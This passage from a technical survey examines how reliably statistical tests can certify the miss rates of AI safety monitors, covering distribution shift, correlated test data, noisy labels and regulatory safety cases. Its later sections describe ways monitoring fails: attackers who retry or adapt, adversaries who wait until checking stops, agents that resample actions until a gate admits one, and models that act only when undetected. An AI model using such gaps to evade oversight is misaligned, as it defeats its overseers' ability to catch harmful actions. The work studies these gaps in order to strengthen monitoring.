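In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned half the cases to calibration and half to evaluation. They used about 238 of the 793 calibration cases to discard thresholds that were worse than another on both cost and accuracy, and to order the rest by observed error. They used the other 555 to run binomial tests on the remaining thresholds in that order. Among the thresholds that passed, the method chose the one with the fewest expert calls. If none passed, it returned no policy.

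The comparison method had the same data and the same candidate thresholds, but accepted any threshold with an observed error at or below the target. Both methods ran on 500 random splits. The following results are for the strong expert and the main probe design:

| | Learn then Test | Plain empirical selection |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that violated the target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that returned a policy | 66.0% | 99.2% |
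| Average accuracy of returned policies | 82.3% | 80.3% |
| Average share of inputs sent to the expert | 45.2% | 20.8% |

Across all four probe designs, the tested method violated its target in 4.2% to 6.4% of trials, and plain selection did so in 41.2% to 47.2%. Plain selection fails so often because it picks the cheapest policy that seems acceptable. That policy's error rate is usually close to the target, so its true error is about as likely to be above the target as below it. The binomial test requires the observed error rate to be some distance below the target. With 555 cases, a threshold passes only if it makes at most 98 errors, or 17.7%.

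These violation rates are estimates. With 793 evaluation cases, the measured error of a policy near the target has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so some policies that meet the target will seem to violate it. The calibration and evaluation halves also come from the same pool, so an unusually easy calibration half leaves a harder evaluation half. Both effects probably make the tested method look slightly worse than it is.

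The guarantee limits the combined error rate, which may not be what a developer of safety monitors needs. Because the data sets contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes inputs, an error rate of 20% could mean that the cascade misses 40% of the high-stakes inputs and makes no other mistakes. Certifying the miss rate would require testing on high-stakes inputs alone, which would leave about half as many cases.

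### Certificates that are rarely issued

With the weak expert and the simplest probe design, the tested method returned a policy in only 18.4% of trials. Returning none is often right, since there may be no acceptable policy or too little evidence for one. But Pona and colleagues count a trial without a policy as one without a violation, so a method that rarely returns a policy can have a low violation rate even if many of the policies it does return are bad.

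In the main setting, 5.6% of trials had a violation and 66.0% returned a policy, so about 8.5% of the returned policies violated the target. The reported range of violation rates, 4.2% to 6.4% of trials, appears to include the weak-expert setting, where only 18.4% of trials returned a policy. If so, between 23% and 35% of the policies returned in that setting violated the target. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the whole procedure returns a bad policy, but a policy that is returned may have less than a 90% chance of meeting the target.

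Haroon and Fleming state the general relationship:

P( violation | certificate issued ) ≤ δ / P( certificate issued ).

When δ is 10% and the procedure issues a certificate in 18.4% of trials, the bound is 54%. On one of the researchers' own tasks, the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of those certificates were false. They recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification with each certificate.

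A developer can also calculate the chance of a certificate before collecting any labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this chance availability. For a monitor fixed in advance with true miss rate r, let k* be the highest number of misses that passes the binomial test for the target α. Availability is then P(X ≤ k*), where X is binomial with n cases and miss rate r.

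The following table applies this to 2,000 harmful transcripts, a target of 2% and a total risk of 5%:

| How the developer tests the monitor | Most misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | If it is 1% | If it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, or first in a fixed order | 29 | nearly 100% | 98% | 48% |
| As one of 100, with Bonferroni | 20 | nearly 100% | 56% | 3% |
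| As one of 10,000, with Bonferroni | 15 | 95% | 16% | 0.2% |

A monitor with a true miss rate of 1.5% meets the target, but it fails the test more often than it passes, even when it is the only monitor tested. The distance between the true error and the target usually matters more than the number of tests. In an example by Priye and colleagues, the target error is 10%, the permitted risk is 5% and the true error is 5%. An 80% chance of certifying one group of cases requires 179 cases. With 50 groups, the same chance for each group requires 450 cases per group. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407 cases.

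Certifying a monitor separately for each type of attack can require many more transcripts. Suppose the developer divides the 2,000 transcripts into ten types of attack, with 200 transcripts each, and gives each type a tenth of the 5% risk, or 0.5%. A monitor with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 200 transcripts of one type about 1.8% of the time. Because this is more than 0.5%, even a perfect result could not certify a 2% miss rate for any single type.

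Priye and colleagues also studied how to merge small groups so that certificates cover as much traffic as possible. With the true error rates known, their planner covered 15.7 percentage points more traffic on average than simply balancing the group sizes. With estimated error rates, the gain fell to 0.5 points, partly because the planner favoured groupings whose estimated error rates were low by chance. Building the groupings on one part of the planning data and choosing among them on another raised the gain to 6.0 points. The advantage over a stronger method based on random groupings averaged only 2.1 points, with a median of zero.

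In the real applications, availability depended heavily on the classifier. A language model making tool calls could get certificates for all its traffic at a target precision of 70%, but for almost none at 90%. A content moderation classifier still covered much of its traffic at 90%.

Repeated checks after deployment can also need many labels. When Priye and colleagues changed how inputs related to correct outcomes in 2.5% of cases, their monitoring detected only 11.3% of such changes within 2,000 checks. Calibrate-Then-Delegate decides on each input as it arrives, but its certificate comes from a single calibration before deployment.

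### Why the certificates use exact tests

Pona et al. and Priye et al. base their certificates on the exact binomial distribution. Haroon and Fleming use the hypergeometric distribution, the binomial's counterpart for sampling without replacement from a finite collection. None of the certificates in these studies relies on Rademacher complexity or self-bounding functions.

The difference is large at these sample sizes. The following table uses the 555 test cases, 20% target and 10% risk from Calibrate-Then-Delegate. The last two rows assume that the complexity is zero, which is the most favourable case for them:

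| Method | Highest observed error that would pass |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial test | 17.7% |
| Hoeffding's inequality for one candidate | 15.4% |
| Rademacher bound with the self-bounding tail for the complexity | 13.7% |
| Textbook Rademacher bound | 4.4% |

Haroon and Fleming also used Hoeffding's inequality to derive a simpler formula for the chance of certification. It was vacuous for every task they checked, because it required many more labels than the roughly 30 above the first threshold. Their exact formula predicted the measured certification rates with an average error of 1.9 percentage points.

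Separate data also remove the need to describe the search. AlphaEvolve's search would be difficult to describe because it wrote its 2,500 probe designs in response to earlier scores.

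## What the certificate assumes about deployment

Testing on fresh data requires no assumptions about the search, but the certificate covers only a single attempt drawn from the same distribution as the labelled cases. It also requires independent cases, correct labels and attackers who don't adapt to the monitor. In the running example, counting the 10,000 candidates gives a certified limit of 2.4% on the winner's miss rate.

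### When the harmful cases change

Let P(x) be the probability of harmful case x in the distribution that the sample came from, and Q(x) its probability in deployment. Let m(x) be 1 if the monitor misses the case and 0 if it catches it. If no case is more than B times likelier in deployment, so that Q(x) ≤ B · P(x) for every x, then

miss rate in deployment = Σ Q(x) · m(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) · m(x) = B · (miss rate under P).

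With B = 10, the 2.4% limit becomes 24%, and above B = 42 the bound is vacuous.

The worst case can occur, for example, if attacks disguised as stories make up 5% of harmful cases under P but half of them in deployment, and the monitor misses only these attacks. A miss rate of 2.4% under P then means that the monitor misses 48% of the stories, and therefore 24% of harmful cases in deployment. Usually a monitor misses some ordinary attacks too, which makes the increase smaller. The Gemini probe misses 8.58% of short attacks and 42.46% of stories, so raising the share of stories in a mixture of the two from 5% to 50% would raise its overall miss rate from 10.3% to 25.5%, a factor of 2.5.

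No finite B exists for kinds of harm that never occur under P, and the monitor might miss every such case. If these cases make up 5% of harmful cases in deployment and the rest are distributed as before, the limit is 0.95 × 2.4% + 5%, or about 7.3%. The developer cannot estimate the 5% from the sample, because it contains none of these cases.

The best reply is to check the monitor on live traffic. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI screens its agents' activity with activation probes and sends a random 5% of what passes to an AI model for a second review. Suppose this random review finds nothing harmful in a month. If 59 harmful actions had passed the probes, the chance that the review included none of them would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 58 got through. If the probes caught 2,000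 harmful actions in the same month, their miss rate was at most 58/2,058, or 2.8%.

This limit covers new kinds of harm, but only those the second reviewer recognises. OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to that reviewer without using the probes, so the random 5% provides no check there.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, states the condition for a related certificate, in which the developer sets the monitor's threshold from the scores of harmful calibration cases. These cases must be exchangeable with the harmful cases in deployment, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint distribution. With n calibration cases, a new harmful case is then equally likely to take any of n + 1 places in the ranking by score. Flagging everything that scores at least as high as the lowest calibration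 case therefore gives an average miss rate of at most 1/(n + 1), or about 2% with 50 cases. To guarantee 1% with 50 cases, the monitor would have to block everything, and Ray notes that such certificates can be valid because the monitor does so.

Ray also points out that a monitor can change the distribution. If it blocks an agent's action, the agent may propose one it would never otherwise have tried. Transcripts recorded without blocking may then give the wrong miss rate. Running the agent with the monitor switched on solves this, but each monitor then needs its own runs, which is feasible for a few finalists but probably impractical for 10,000 candidates.

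### Two thousand transcripts from one hundred templates

Suppose the developer's testers produced the 2,000 harmful transcripts by filling in each of 100 templates 20 times. If a monitor always treats transcripts from the same template alike, the winner's 20 misses amount to one missed template out of 100. The exact limit for the best of 10,000 candidates is then about 14% instead of 2.4%. Even for a single monitor fixed in advance, the limit rises from 1.45% to 4.7%.

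The dependence is usually weaker than this. Let ρ be the correlation between missing one transcript and missing another from the same template. With 20 transcripts per template, the variance of the observed miss rate is 1 + 19ρ times what it would be for independent transcripts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Independent transcripts with the same variance |
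|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,026 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 190 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |

A developer who doesn't know the correlation ρ can still get a valid limit by choosing one transcript at random from each template. If the templates are independent, this gives 100 independent cases, for which the exact limit is 14% with one miss and 11% with none. Leaving out the other transcripts discards some information if ρ is low.

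Writing more variations of the same templates does little to lower the limit. Writing more templates helps much more. For example, 2,000 transcripts from 1,000 templates have a design effect of at most 2, so they are worth at least 1,000 independent transcripts. Actions within a long recording of an agent's behaviour are also correlated, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) counts each complete episode, rather than each action, as one trial.

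### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can bias the miss rate in either direction. If someone labels a harmless transcript as harmful and the monitor correctly lets it through, it counts as a miss, which makes the observed miss rate too high. Overlooking a harmful transcript is more dangerous, because the transcript never enters the harmful sample, and cases that are hard for people to recognise are probably hard for monitors too. If labellers overlook 5% of harmful cases, and the monitor misses half of those and 1% of the rest, its true miss rate is 3.45%, but the rate estimated from the sample would be about 1%.

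Expert labels are expensive, so many developers use a language model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance α by combining a small set of human labels with a large set of labels from such a judge. The human labels provide estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable outputs it flags. A model that fails at exactly the rate α would be flagged at the rate

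α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α.

The model passes only if the judge flags it at a rate below α′ by a margin. At a 5% risk of error, this margin is

1.645 · √( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ),

where n_J is the number of judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the human-labelled set. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the judge, so collecting more judge labels cannot remove them.

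In one example, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and the tolerance is 25%. There are 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures. The model passes if the judge flags fewer than 22.2% of its outputs. A model that truly fails 20.3% of the time would be flagged at that rate on average, so it would pass about half the time. With the 100 human labels alone, it could have at most 17 failures to pass, which would happen about a quarter of the time.

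At the low error rates that matter for monitors, the same judge makes the test worse. Suppose the tolerance is 2% and there are 500 human labels, ten of them failures. The model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 5.0% of its outputs. But the judge flags 5% of acceptable outputs, so even a nearly flawless model would pass only about half the time. In a test using only the 500 human labels, a model could have up to four failures and still pass, so a flawless model would always pass. For rare errors, a judge is useful only if its false positives are rare and the developer knows their rate precisely.

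Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which judge labels improve on human labels alone, and their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and model safety data agreed with these predictions. They use the term "Oracle Gap" for the power lost by having to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, a competing approach, was often more powerful in their tests but doesn't measure the judge's two error rates separately. The 1.645 in their margin comes from a normal distribution, so the test may be unreliable when the human-labelled set contains only a few failures.

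### Attackers who can try again

A limit of 2.4% per attempt gives much less protection against someone who can make many attempts. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.024)³⁰ ≈ 52%.

The chance depends heavily on how the misses are related:

| Number of tries | The monitor misses all or none | Independent misses | No two misses ever coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
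| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 22% | 24% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 52% | 72% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 91% | 100% |

Thirty rewordings of one request may be close to the first column of percentages, while thirty different approaches may be closer to the second.

The union bound covers every column. To keep the chance of any miss in 30 tries below 5%, the developer can certify a miss rate of 0.17% per try. For the best of 10,000 candidates, this requires zero misses on about 7,300 harmful transcripts. The developer can instead limit the number of tries, for example by suspending an account after its first flagged request. An attacker then needs a new account after each failure, although false alarms would also lock out innocent users.

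The AI system can also make repeated attempts to pass a check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that checks each action an agent proposes and admits 5% of unsafe ones. If the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions until the gate admits one, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% within ten proposals and 92% within fifty. This is the same selection problem as in the search for a monitor, except that the agent is selecting among its own proposals. It can happen even if the agent intends no harm.

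Their remedy is for the gate to choose the whole set of permitted actions before it receives any proposal. If this set has at most a 5% chance of containing an unsafe action, the agent has at most a 5% chance of executing an unsafe proposal at that step, however many proposals it makes. Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible agent requires this condition. A gate can meet it fairly easily for a short list of commands, but this is much harder for free text, where nobody can check every possible action in advance.

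They also prove a limit for every gate. Suppose two situations require different decisions, but the distributions of the gate's information in the two situations differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Then the gate's risk of admitting something unsafe plus its chance of failing to be useful is at least 1 − δ. If δ is 10% and the risk is 2.4%, the gate can guarantee a useful decision at most 12.4% of the time in such situations.

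Many harmful tasks take several steps, so the risk also depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task. Suppose there are four milestones, the agent fails all ten tests at each, and we want to show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The test results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

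The calculation is simplest when every milestone has the same success rate. The highest rate consistent with the 40 failures is 8.8%, because the probability of 40 straight failures at that rate is (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰, or about 2.5%. An agent that starts over after each failure needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the probability of at least one is at most 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and the probability of that exceeds 1% by the eleventh attempt. The same evidence therefore supports a much longer deployment when security measures force an agent to start over after each failure.

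This result depends on the transport assumption, which is that at every point in deployment, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is no higher than in the tests. The tests cannot check this assumption. Limiting the average chance is not enough. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has a method that always works, and otherwise it always fails. It then passes each milestone 1% of the time on average, but it also passes two milestones 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as it would if the attempts were independent.

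### Adversaries who respond to the certificate

An attacker who learns which cases a monitor misses can concentrate on them. In the earlier bound, the attacker chooses Q after seeing the monitor, so the developer cannot assume any particular B. A monitor that misses 2.4% of a fixed distribution may miss every case the attacker sends. Ray proves that a miss rate calibrated on ordinary cases need not hold if an attacker can make even limited changes to what the monitor reads.

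Singh studies adversaries who wait. Suppose an evaluator observes a system, issues a certificate and then stops checking. An adversary who leaves the system alone until then produces exactly the same observations as no adversary at all, so no test can tell the two apart. If the certificate permits H further trials, and the evaluator certifies unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, the expected number of extra harmful events can be as high as

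H · (v − p) · (1 − γ),

where p is the rate of harmful events without an attack and v is the rate with one. For example, suppose a monitor faces 1,000 harmful attempts after certification, and an attack raises its miss rate from 2% to 50%. If 95% of good monitors receive a certificate, the expected number of extra misses is 456.

A stricter test does not solve this. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out an event rate one percentage point above a reference rate of 45% would require about 23,000 trials, but only 40 were available. Even with those trials, the evaluator would know nothing about an attack that began afterwards. Such an attack would not contradict the certificate, which bounds the error rate only during the assessment.

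Singh tested this in two simulated environments. In RoCo, where language models coordinate several robots, attacks that began after certification led to commands that brought robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes, though not necessarily to collisions. In a randomised comparison on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools, Singh found 1.98 additional security violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

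The remedy is to keep checking and to make the certificate revocable. Against an adversary who knew the monitoring rule, continued monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Some of this reduction may have come from the system completing fewer tasks once the evaluator revoked its permission. Singh also proves that, under a suitable rule, the number of violations above a set rate grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of trials, so the excess per trial shrinks over time. This requires someone to label outcomes correctly throughout deployment.

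### Certificates in regulation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the main regulatory frameworks for AI require evidence of safety without stating what error rate is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then show whether a system meets this standard. This way, the engineers who do the testing don't make the political decision about how much harm is acceptable.

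They take aviation as their model rather than proposing a general figure for the failure probability. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing alone cannot establish so low a rate. By the rule of three, certifying it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Levy and Perl recommend two tests, RoMA and gRoMA, which make small random changes to an input and record the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. RoMA fits a bell curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability of an error. The estimate can be far lower than the number of tests alone would support, but it is only as reliable as the curve's fit to the scores. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow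 a bell curve, and mention language models given text with typing errors as an example.

gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error. With 2,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.7 percentage points, more than the entire certified miss rate in the running example. The method also excludes malicious attacks, which are the main reason for having many safety monitors. And if a developer tested one version after another until one passed, the authority would need a correction for selection.

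### Certificates in safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A certificate can support one step of that argument, but other evidence has to show that the certificate's assumptions hold in that context.

OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. They recommend live monitoring with high recall (a low miss rate) and thresholds for blocking models that recognise when they are being tested. The reported recommendations give no maximum miss rate or confidence level. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will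 be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its procedures. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and that a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The ability to stop output makes permission revocable, as Singh recommends, but it helps only if a monitor notices the problem.

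OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage of development and several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. Two monitors that each miss 2.4% of harmful cases would together miss 0.06% if their errors were independent, but still 2.4% if they missed the same cases. A developer does not need to know how the errors overlap if it treats the combination as a single candidate and tests it on harmful cases. OpenAI promises "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" but specifies no error rate or confidence level for the reviews.

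Common standards may eventually supply these numbers. In September, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027.

Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR, which will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, including that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would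 be detectable.

A certified miss rate could make a record without alerts good evidence that there were no attempts at subversion. If a monitor misses at most 2.4% of attempts, even a single attempt would trigger an alert with at least 97.6% probability. But this reasoning holds only if real attempts resemble the labelled ones used for the certificate. A model that acted only when it expected to escape detection could also leave a record without alerts.
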